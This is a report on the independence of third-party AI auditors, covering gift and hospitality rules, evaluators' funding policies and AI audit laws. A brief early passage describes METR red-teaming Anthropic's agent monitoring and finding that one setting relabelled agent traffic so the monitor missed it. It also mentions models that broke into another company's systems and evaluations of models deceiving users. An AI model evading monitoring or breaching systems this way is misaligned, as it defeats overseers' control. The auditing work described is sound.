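# Independence of third-party AI auditors: rules on gifts, hospitality and closeness to the audited company

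## What AI auditors do and what independence from the developer means

A third-party AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that checks the models, practices or safety claims of an AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Many of these outsiders run tests without giving a formal audit opinion and are better called evaluators. The developer owns the model, controls the premises and often pays for the audit. Conflict-of-interest rules exist to stop this from influencing what the auditor reports.

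### Who does the work and who relies on it

Nonprofits have so far done much of the work that involves the closest contact with developers. In March 2026 one staff member of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes that visit and a later one, in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. Paid firms are also entering the field. Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Governments test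 models before release through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding law firms, accounting firms and security testers to the pool of auditors.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most assessments measured what a model could do and, increasingly, what it tended to do, such as deceive its users. Few examined how the company managed risk. Most evaluators had access to the model only through its API, the interface that customers' software uses. Evaluators who work inside the company's office can find more. At Anthropic, METR discovered that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring missed it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure.

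The people who rely on the results include business customers, government agencies, investors, insurers and lawmakers, and hardly any of them could repeat the work. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. It adds two practical conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can keep doing so over time.

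### Conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who was writing about medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) separates a professional's primary interest from secondary ones. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. Secondary interests are other things the professional may want, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on judgement about the primary one (as quoted in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, Spevick, 2003).

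An AI auditor's primary interest is an accurate account of the developer's models and practices. Secondary interests might include the next contract, a future job or a holiday. Thompson (2009) argues in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that most secondary interests are legitimate, and objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rule-writers concentrate on money because they can count it and regulate it fairly, but Thompson does not think it corrupts people more than ambition or friendship does.

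Under this definition, a conflict of interest is a situation and does not require misconduct. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even if they write a scathing report about the company. People in that position often say money would never sway them, and they may be right. But investigating their motives would be intrusive, outsiders could seldom settle the question, and, as Thompson points out, decision makers do not always know their own motives.

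Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) judges severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the benefit, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. The potential harm rises with the importance of the primary interest and the number of people a decision affects, and falls when someone independent reviews the work.

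AI auditing looks like a hard case by this measure. Testing standards are new, so evaluators have wide discretion. Their contracts are usually confidential, which makes outside review difficult. The products they examine also reach a very large number of people.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) divides auditor independence, which conflicts of interest threaten, into two parts. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that the auditor reaches a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that the auditor avoids circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

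That imagined third party need not be an accountant, but must understand the matter and weigh every relevant fact that the auditor knows or ought to know. Because the test depends on those facts rather than on public opinion, a secret payment fails it even if the payment never becomes public, and a baseless rumour does not affect the result.

An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing so, or the reverse. An auditor who owns shares in the developer but still writes a scathing report on it is independent in fact but not in appearance. An evaluator with no ties to the developer may appear independent and still go too easy on it out of long-standing admiration, a bias that no gift rule will detect.

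The appearance of bias can justify a rule against accepting gifts from a developer, even without proof that gifts bias evaluators. Suppose two evaluators examine the same model with equal care and both find it safe, but one of them has accepted a holiday from the developer. An insurer reading the two reports cannot tell whether the holiday affected that evaluator's judgement, so the insurer has good reason to give that report less weight, although it is just as accurate. An audit is supposed to give outsiders grounds for confidence, and the holiday has removed some of those grounds.

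Thompson treats maintaining public confidence as a separate purpose of conflict-of-interest policy, and warns that distrust of one professional can spread to colleagues and institutions. The National Academies committee adds that many professional decisions are close calls, which people accept only if they trust whoever made them.

Thompson, however, objects to rules that tell professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. He argues that this wording makes a conflict sound less serious than it is, because it implies that a real one begins only when judgement has actually gone wrong. It also lets people who know little about the facts condemn proper conduct. IESBA's use of an informed third party as the standard partly answers the second objection. A free holiday would trouble almost any informed observer, but it is debatable whether a sandwich at a working meeting would, so appearance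 alone is a weak reason to ban it.

### What can pass from developer to auditor

A gift here is anything of value that an auditor receives without paying the market price. Hospitality is a gift of meals, entertainment, transport or lodging. Developers can also give auditors benefits that are not gifts, such as a fee for work. It helps to sort these benefits by their purpose and by who gains from them.

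| Class of benefit | What it includes | Who else could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| What the work needs | Access to models, records and staff; API credits for the tests; a desk; a secure laptop | Often nobody, since only the developer has the systems |
| What benefits the auditor's organisation | Fees, donations, spare API credits, continued access for future projects | Other clients, donors or governments, except for the access |
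| What benefits the individual | Equity, meals, entertainment, transport, lodging, job prospects, friendship | The individual or the individual's employer, for travel and meals |

Some items belong in more than one row. For example, developers give evaluators API credits, which are free use of their models, to run tests. Credits spent on testing the developer's own model are a working tool, while credits left over for unrelated research are closer to a donation. The developer can usually withdraw the credits in both cases. For this reason, Adan and colleagues count an evaluator that relies on a provider's credits as only partly in control of its resources, but treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs.

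Continued access is the most awkward item because an evaluator needs access to do the job, but the prospect of future access gives its organisation a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The organisation cannot easily buy a substitute, because no other supplier has the same unreleased model.

Audit fees can be large enough to affect an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting weeks to a few months would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. They note that in other fields, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to its independence. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist auditor would struggle to keep every client below that share. Brundage and colleagues also want payment never to depend on the findings, but they consider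 this insufficient because an auditor may still believe that being hired again depends on what it finds.

Benefits to a person usually cause more concern than benefits to an institution. The National Academies committee is more concerned about payments that add to a professional's own income than about payments that support a whole institution and are overseen by it. The distinction is weaker in a very small evaluation group, where staff could lose their jobs if one funder left.

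### Self-interest, familiarity and intimidation

IESBA sorts the ways circumstances can undermine an accountant's judgement into categories, which it calls threats. A self-interest threat is the risk that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence judgement or behaviour. The clearest example is equity, because an evaluator who owns shares in a developer loses money if a damning report lowers their value. Hoping for a job or a renewed contract also gives an evaluator a reason to report favourably.

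A familiarity threat is the risk that a long or close relationship with a company will make the auditor too sympathetic to its interests or too ready to accept its work. This can happen even if no money changes hands. An evaluator who has eaten lunch with an engineering team for six months may find it harder to write that the team was careless, or may stop asking for proof.

An intimidation threat is the risk that actual or perceived pressure will deter the auditor from acting objectively. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker to describe how people who depend on industry infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access. The developer does not have to threaten anything, because everyone involved knows that it controls the accounts used for access.

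IESBA's two other categories of threat cover auditors who review their own earlier work and auditors who promote a client's position, but gifts and hospitality seldom create either. One circumstance can create several threats. For example, an evaluator who hopes to keep their access to the developer faces a self-interest threat, and also an intimidation threat if they fear losing that access.

### Forbid, cap, disclose or recuse

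An organisation can control these threats by banning outright any benefit that the audit does not need. A ban is easy to understand and avoids arguments about whether a particular dinner was too generous. The organisation cannot ban access to the model, because auditors need that access to do their work. Charnock and colleagues want the parties to agree access rights in the contract before the work starts, so that a developer is less able to restrict access once awkward findings appear.

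A cap permits benefits up to a set value or frequency, which avoids disputes over trivial items such as coffee. But a benefit's influence may not depend on its price. The National Academies committee warns that small gifts can help to create and sustain a relationship, and that the recipient may not notice the effect. A cap on the value of each meal also doesn't limit the number of meals.

Disclosure means telling those who rely on the audit what the auditor received. It takes little effort, and other measures depend on it because nobody can restrict an interest they don't know about. Thompson nevertheless considers it usually insufficient. Readers may not know how to interpret the information, may have no alternative, or may even become more trusting when they should be wary. The lack of an alternative is especially clear in AI, where a reader who distrusts the only evaluator with inside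 access cannot turn to another.

Recusal removes a person with a conflict of interest from the work it affects, and it can be partial. Brundage and colleagues, aware that many AI experts hold equity in AI companies, would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, and suggest that a developer's recent employees might serve as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. A cooling-off period requires a gap between working for an auditor and working for a company it audits, in either order. Rotation replaces evaluators before they grow too close to the developer's staff, but the auditor loses people who have learned the developer's systems. All three measures are hard to staff because the field has few spare experts.

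### An invented three-day visit

In a hypothetical case, two evaluators from a nonprofit travel to another city to spend three days at a developer's office, testing how well the company monitors its internal AI agents. The developer offers each of them a desk, a company laptop, lunch every day, dinner at a restaurant on the second evening, a car to and from the airport, and a hotel room.

The auditor needs the desk for the work, and it has little personal value, so it raises no real self-interest threat. Its position matters, though, because a desk in the middle of the monitoring team creates a familiarity threat that a separate room would reduce. Bank supervision offers a precedent for a separate room. Charnock and colleagues note that in European Central Bank inspections, the inspected bank must provide secured offices and workstations in a lockable room.

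The laptop also has a security purpose, since it keeps sensitive material on a machine the developer controls. But if the developer can use that control to read the evaluators' notes or cut off their accounts, the laptop creates an intimidation threat. If the evaluators may keep it afterwards, it is also a gift, which creates a self-interest threat.

A lunch provided by the developer costs little, and the threat to the evaluators' independence is mainly familiarity. Eating with employees can be useful, because they may say things in casual conversation that they would not put in a formal record. But evaluators can pay for their own food and still have that conversation.

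Dinner is harder to defend because the work does not require a restaurant, the evaluators gain personally, and an evening of socializing over wine builds the kind of sympathy that creates a familiarity threat. It also raises a self-interest threat, which is small if the meal is modest and larger if the evaluators start to look forward to the next one.

The airport car is a minor self-interest threat because it saves the evaluators or their employer a fare. If a member of the audited team rides with them, it is also a familiarity threat.

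The hotel is probably the most expensive item. The evaluators' employer would normally pay for the room, so an ordinary room mostly saves the nonprofit money, while a suite benefits the evaluator staying in it. Both benefits create self-interest threats. An intimidation threat can arise if the evaluators need more time and must ask the developer to extend the booking. In one real case, METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. The nonprofit could remove the hotel threats by paying for the rooms itself, but it would still need the developer to let the evaluators back into the building.

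## What AI evaluators' own policies allow and forbid

The two evaluators in the invented visit would get little help from the conflict-of-interest rules that AI evaluators publish. Four organisations have publicly explained how they handle money from developers or their staff: METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Their published terms cover fees, donations, financial interests and free use of models, but none mention dinners, gifts, taxis or hotel rooms.

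The terms come from four different kinds of document. METR has a short summary on its About page, with a link to a longer policy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains "some details" of an internal policy. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* combines a consulting policy with financial statements and staff rules. AVERI is a think tank that promotes auditing and plans pilot audits. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes who funds it but does not set out a policy. A rule missing from these pages may still exist in an internal handbook, so a gap is not evidence that an evaluator forbids or permits something.

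### Fees

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract to assist the European AI Office. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising and helps keep that research accurate. On the page where it explains this, METR describes its practice so far but does not promise never to charge a developer.

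By contrast, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, because it thinks evaluators deserve fair pay and wants the field to model itself on larger, established industries. It says it will do this until other ways of paying look promising. Its pay may never depend on the outcome of the work, and it takes no "miscellaneous grants or investments" outside the contract from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

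The limit on grants matters because a grant on top of the fee isn't payment for a defined piece of work. With a fee, neither side owes the other anything once the work is done and paid for. A grant gives the evaluator a reason to feel grateful, and the developer can choose not to give another. But an evaluator paid only a market fee still hopes for the next contract. Outsiders would also struggle to check what "fair market value" is, because the field has only a handful of large buyers and most contracts are confidential.

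FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, but its reason is that it does not want a charity to subsidise private companies. By that reasoning, METR's unpaid evaluations are a gift from METR's donors to the developers. The donors could answer that they are paying for published findings that the public would otherwise not get. That is a good answer, but it is weaker when the developer controls what METR publishes.

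FAR.AI caps its revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its total annual revenue. The cap covers all such developers combined, so it is much stricter than a limit of 10% or 15% per client. It also covers charities acting on a developer's behalf, so a company cannot get around it by paying through its foundation. If FAR.AI took in $10 million in a year, at most $1 million could come from developers. That would pay for one to three basic audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $300,000 to $600,000 each. The cap protects the organisation as a whole, but it would do less for a team inside it that did only paid work for developers.

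FAR.AI is also paid to give advice. It identifies gaps and makes recommendations, and the client decides whether to implement them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advisory or remediation services to the companies they evaluate, by analogy with the American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. They worry that the advice could be worth more than the evaluation, or could compromise it. An evaluator who tells a developer how to fix its monitoring, and later tests that monitoring, is assessing the results of its own advice. FAR.AI's published policy has no clause that separates advice from evaluation.

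### Donations from employees

METR and AVERI disagree outright about accepting money from people who work at the leading AI companies. METR cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The words "at the direction of" also rule out donations that employees make through an intermediary fund. METR's sentence does not mention former employees or people who have invested in the companies.

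According to Brundage, AVERI's donors include several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier companies, and no single donor supplies a majority of its funding. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. Neither source gives the share that came from company employees.

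The Decoder quotes Brundage defending these donors on the grounds that they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. If so, their money would push an auditor towards severity, whereas the usual worry is leniency. This could well be true of the people who have given so far. But an employee of an AI company often owns shares in it, and may work alongside the people under assessment. A business customer reading an audit cannot tell a donor who wants a tough audit from one who wants a friendly auditor.

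Under METR's rule, nobody has to judge donors' motives, which is the main attraction of any rule based only on circumstances. The rule means METR loses some donations from well-informed people who care about its work. METR can afford this, since its *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. The loss would matter more to a new organisation with fewer donors. AVERI acts mainly as a think tank, and its position would be harder to defend if it began issuing opinions on its donors' employers.

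### Free credits

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does accept free model access and free tokens, the units in which developers meter use of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided both. METR describes the free tokens as "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

If Anthropic charged METR to look for faults in its model, nobody would learn more, and a bill for every query would discourage long tests. Free tokens for general research and engineering are different because they can replace spending the evaluator would otherwise have made. If it would have bought $1 million of model use for its own software work, a gift of the same credits leaves it $1 million better off, which it can spend on salaries, although its accounts would show no payment from a developer.

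METR does not state on that page what its free tokens are worth or how it divides them between tests and other work. With those two figures, an outsider could judge how much the distinction matters. METR's claim to financial independence is barely affected if most of the tokens go to testing, but if most go to engineering, METR depends on developers for something it would otherwise have to buy.

Brundage says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI API credits, but he does not say whether AVERI accepted them. Apollo and FAR.AI do not mention credits in their published terms. It is unclear whether free credits would count as revenue under FAR.AI's cap.

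### Shares, families and friends

Only Apollo Research's published terms deal with an evaluator's own finances. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation from that specific evaluation. The published terms do not define a financial interest or name the person who decides, so it is unclear whether an index fund with a small holding in Alphabet, or a spouse's shares, would count.

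Kalkar and colleagues endorse a more exact rule from Stosz and co-authors (2025), which would recuse people who hold direct equity in the evaluated company or whose immediate family members do. Including family is sensible, because an evaluator whose husband stands to lose $200,000 from a damning report has much the same conflict as one who would lose it personally. The word "direct" is presumably meant to exempt people who hold the company's shares only through a broad fund and could hardly avoid doing so.

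Friendship is harder to write a rule for, and none of the four published statements includes one. They also contain no cooling-off period for evaluators who want to work for a company they have assessed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such a period could also cover the developer's competitors, but note that it limits people's career options and so makes evaluators harder to recruit. They think excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would be impractical because too few people have the expertise, so they put more weight on disclosing and managing particular conflicts.

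Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to deal with political and ideological conflicts of interest as well as financial and personal ones, but they think the field needs more research on how to gauge them. An evaluator who strongly believes that AI is dangerous, or that it isn't, could let that belief influence a close judgement. It is unclear what such a person should disclose, or how anyone would enforce a disclosure rule.

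### Dinners and hotel rooms

Suppose the developer in the invented visit takes both evaluators to a restaurant. Under Apollo's published terms, the dinner is not a fee that depends on the findings, and it would be odd to call one meal a "grant", an "investment" or a financial interest in the company. FAR.AI's cap applies to the organisation's revenue, which would not normally include a meal eaten by a member of staff. METR's employee-donation rule covers gifts of money to METR. The same reasoning applies to a hotel room that the developer books and pays for.

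Two of METR's more general commitments might cover the dinner. METR says it will mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose in its reports any that remain. If it considers a restaurant meal a conflict, it would have to avoid or disclose the meal, but it is unclear from the summary on its About page whether it does.

FAR.AI has an anti-bribery policy with "zero-tolerance for any corruption", but its specific prohibition is on making, offering or promising improper payments and advantages. Most of the wording covers what FAR.AI's people might give, whereas the problem in an evaluation is what they might receive. Accepting a lavish trip in return for a lenient report would surely breach the spirit of the policy, which staff must follow as well as the letter. Accepting an ordinary dinner with no conditions, which a developer is likely to offer, probably would not.

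The closest thing to a hospitality rule in these documents comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Its examples of conflicts of interest include a grantee paying for an Open Philanthropy staff member to attend an event, unless the grantee treats other attendees the same way. They also include personal social or financial benefits that people offer staff because of where they work. Listing these as conflicts does not ban them.

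The exception for equal treatment is useful, but evaluators need to adopt it with care. A conference that gives every speaker lunch is not trying to win over any particular speaker. A developer's free canteen might look similar, since all employees eat there, but the evaluator is there to judge the host, which a conference speaker usually isn't, and may eat at the host's expense every day for weeks. Equal treatment removes the suspicion of special favour, but the evaluator still receives a benefit from the host.

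In the table, "no mention" means only that the public document described above contains no rule or statement on the point.

| Organisation | Fees | Donations | Equity | Gifts and meals | Travel and lodging | Credits | Personal relationships | Disclosure | Internal enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Has not accepted funding from AI companies | None by or at the direction of frontier-company employees | No mention | No mention | No mention | Uses free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering | No mention | Unmitigated conflicts, in its assessment reports | No mention |
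| Apollo Research | Generally market rate; never contingent on outcome | No grants or investments outside contracts from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Recusal for a financial interest | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention | Recusal; no decision-maker named |
| FAR.AI | Market rate where practical; for-profit developers supply at most 10% of revenue | Cap includes charities acting for developers | No mention | No mention; general anti-bribery policy | No mention | No mention | No mention | Share of revenue from developers; paid work behind publications | Leadership approves engagements; whistleblower policy |
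| AVERI, per Brundage | No mention | Takes money from non-executive employees and alumni of frontier companies; no majority donor | No mention | No mention | No mention | Offers from five companies | No mention | Names many of its donors | A board; no conflict procedure described |

### Who would notice a breach

METR commits to disclosing conflicts of interest in the assessment report itself, so an insurer reading a report on a developer's monitoring does not have to search METR's website for them. FAR.AI commits to publishing the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for for-profit developers, and to making clear when paid consulting has informed a piece of research. The fraction helps readers judge how much FAR.AI depends on this income, but it does not identify which developers paid.

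FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that contain no confidential information, and has turned down contracts that would restrict this right. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitive damage. Non-disclosure agreements often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign an agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on publicly available models.

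Inside the organisations, enforcement depends mostly on managers. FAR.AI's leadership must approve every engagement, based on whether the work fits its mission. Staff who suspect illegal or dishonest conduct can go to a supervisor, the chief executive or a board member, and anyone who retaliates against them risks dismissal. This procedure is the most detailed among the four organisations. It is unclear whether it would catch an evaluator who accepted a weekend in a good hotel, because the published terms do not forbid that.

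Outsiders can check very little of this. Adan and colleagues tried to judge the independence of evaluation projects from public documents, but the contract terms were undisclosed, so they had to rely on observable indicators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Until something like this exists, an evaluator that breaks its own conflict-of-interest policy mainly risks its reputation, and only if someone discovers the breach.

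### AEF-1 and the developers' guidance

The AI Evaluator Forum, of which AVERI is a founding member, has written a shared standard, AEF-1, for third-party evaluations of developers' systems. Some of AVERI's staff helped write it. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. An evaluator that drew nearly all its income from one developer could meet this requirement by disclosing this dependence.

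AVERI regards AEF-1 as only a start. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would cover, for example, whether auditors should use company laptops and whether sensitive discussions should happen on site. A rule on who pays for the auditors' hotel would also fit there.

In 2026 the Forum also endorsed placing evaluators inside developers and published minimum conditions for it. Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions when they say that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage relevant conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and "outcome-contingent payments (or other rewards)" from them. "Other rewards" could include a holiday, but on the natural reading only if it depends on the outcome of the evaluation. The wording would therefore not cover a dinner that the developer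 buys before there are any findings.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes how its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate". Its summary gives three purposes for them: to confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims, to add "robust methodological independence", and to supplement the developer's expertise. Methodological independence means roughly that a second team tests the claim in its own way. This is valuable because two teams with different methods are less likely to make the same mistake. But it doesn't limit what the evaluator accepts from the developer, so an evaluator could design every test itself and still have the developer pay its living expenses.

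Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Under his proposal, the developer could redact sensitive or confidential information but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. This rule would protect a report once it is written, but it can't prevent gifts and friendships from influencing what evaluators decide to write.

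Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree on a contract before an assessment. It would include safeguards for the evaluator's independence, so it would be a good place to settle who pays for meals, transport and rooms. Agreeing in advance that each side pays for its own staff is much easier than refusing hospitality the host has already arranged.

### The case for accepting a working lunch

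Someone who has done this work might find a ban on free lunches silly. The engineers who built the monitoring system eat in the developer's canteen, and a good evaluator wants to know them. Evaluators who leave the building for lunch every day lose time and miss conversations in which people mention things that nobody wrote down.

The objection is right that conversations with staff are useful and that going out takes time. Charnock and colleagues note that staff have practical knowledge that formal documents seldom record, and that talking to them directly lets evaluators compare the official account with what people experience. Employees may even reveal concerns they have not raised with management. If going out takes 40 minutes a day, an evaluator on a three-week visit loses ten hours, which is more than a working day.

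But none of this depends on who pays. An evaluator can eat with the same engineers and have their own employer buy their lunch. At $25 a meal, lunch for one person on 15 working days comes to $375, or 0.125% of a $300,000 audit. METR already covers similar expenses, since it caters lunch and dinner for its staff and reimburses job candidates for travel and lodging.

A company canteen may have no way to charge evaluators for meals. This is the best practical objection to a strict rule against free meals, but it is a small one. The developer can invoice the evaluator's employer at a flat daily rate, or the evaluators can bring food or have it delivered. If the developer cannot take the money, the evaluator could accept the meal and record it. This exception should stay narrow, because evaluators could also use the awkwardness of paying to excuse letting the developer buy them a restaurant meal.

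A canteen is also not always the best place for a candid conversation. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. A worried engineer is unlikely to speak openly with a manager sitting nearby. They might say more in a private interview or on a walk, though a public café would be a poor place to discuss a company's security. Evaluators can also attend team meetings, watch demonstrations and read internal messaging channels, if the contract gives them access. These take more arranging than lunch, but they produce evidence that is easier to record and check.

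Paying does not remove the familiarity threat. To address it, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, or having co-workers who are not based at the developer's office periodically review the findings. The second option seems particularly well suited to the lunch problem, because the embedded evaluator can keep the useful contacts while someone who has never met the engineers checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

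The objection therefore applies to a rule that forbids eating together, but not to one that makes evaluators pay. Flights and hotels are a larger expense. Twenty nights at $250 cost $5,000, which METR could easily cover but a small group without steady funding might not. An evaluator that charges fees, as Apollo does, can include travel in its price. The developer still pays for the hotel indirectly, but the amount is fixed before the work starts, and the evaluators choose the hotel and can extend their stay without asking the company they are investigating.

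## What AI laws and government rules require of independent auditors

Laws on AI auditors' independence have so far focused mainly on financial and employment ties. The audit rules in New York City, the European Union and Illinois bar various financial ties between auditors and the companies they examine, but do not limit dinners, flights or hotel rooms. Evaluators who work for governments must follow strict gift rules, though these were not written specifically for AI.

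### Tests of independence

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" about everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Someone who recently left the vendor could therefore audit its tool if they had never worked on it and had no such financial interest.

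The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for a yearly audit of their compliance, including how they manage risks from the algorithms that choose what users see. Under Article 37, the audit firm must have no conflict of interest with the platform. It can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. The ten-year limit is weak protection against familiarity because it applies to the firm, so the same person could audit the platform every year for a decade.

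The EU AI Act relies on "notified bodies", which national authorities approve to check certain high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices and some biometric systems, before they go on sale. Article 31 requires these bodies to be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and other operators with an economic interest in the system. Their staff can't help design or market the systems they assess, and the bodies can't sell consultancy that would conflict with their independence.

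The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which include the leading chatbots. Companies that sign it agree to independent external evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this requirement depends on finding qualified assessors, who are scarce. Under the code, evaluators qualify through expertise, information security and a promise to protect commercial secrets, so accepting a paid holiday from the developer would not disqualify them. Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model after release. This obligation makes free access look less like a favour, though the developer still has a large say in who gets it.

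Illinois will require leading AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, which California and New York do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's results.

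The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would obviously count, but it is less clear whether reselling the developer's products would. Shares held by an individual auditor may also fall outside the ban, because the ban applies to the "third party" that the developer retains, which will usually be a firm. The firm's report would still have to list any conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on the audit.

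California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register with a state agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered agencies to meet some of the deadlines about a year early.

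According to the official summary published by CalMatters, the California bill also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company while they take part in the audit. It prohibits an audit when any interest or relationship, financial or not, could reasonably be thought to threaten the auditor's independence. This test covers friendship most plainly because it includes the word "relationship". An auditor who had been on holiday with the developer's head of safety would have trouble passing it, even if each had paid their own way.

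### Would a hotel room break the law?

Suppose an Illinois auditor spends three weeks at a developer's office in 2028, and the developer pays for a good hotel. Visits like this are likely, because the Act lets developers insist that auditors read sensitive material on the premises. The developer has probably complied with the Act, because the hotel room doesn't give either party a stake in the other, and the payment doesn't depend on the audit's results unless someone attaches that condition.

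The auditor might have to list the hotel as a conflict of interest, although the Act leaves that term undefined too. If the hotel did appear in the report, the public would probably learn about it, because the developer must publish the report. The developer may redact only what it needs to for reasons such as trade secrets, security and public safety, and it would be hard to justify redacting a hotel bill as a trade secret.

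Under the Digital Services Act, accepting a luxury holiday from the audited platform would surely count as a conflict of interest, but whether accepting an ordinary dinner would is open to argument. Under New York City's rules, accepting a dinner from the vendor is neither employment nor a financial interest, so it could disqualify an auditor only under the general requirement of impartial judgement.

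These laws could also restrict gifts by requiring auditors to follow professional standards. Illinois requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires proven professional ethics, based in particular on codes of practice or appropriate standards. Large accounting firms, which have done many of the audits under the Digital Services Act, have a professional code that restricts gifts. A small AI evaluation nonprofit usually doesn't belong to a profession with such a code. An Illinois court might read the state's phrase as including the accountants' gift rules, or as covering only how auditors gather and test evidence.

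### Who checks, and who pays the fine

Most of the penalties fall on the audited company. In New York City, employers and employment agencies face a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day they use an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill would fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general could sue. Because the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a first fine would always be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause sets no fine for an auditor that hides its shares in the developer, though fraud laws might apply.

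Unusually, the EU AI Act also penalises the auditor. A notified body that breaches the independence requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, and the national authority can suspend or withdraw its approval. Losing approval could be worse than the fine for a specialist firm, because the firm could no longer do the work.

| Instrument | Test of independence | Gifts or hospitality | Who checks | Penalty |
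|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | No role in the tool; no job with, or financial interest in, employer or vendor during the audit | No specific rule | City consumer protection department | $500 to $1,500 per violation, on employers |
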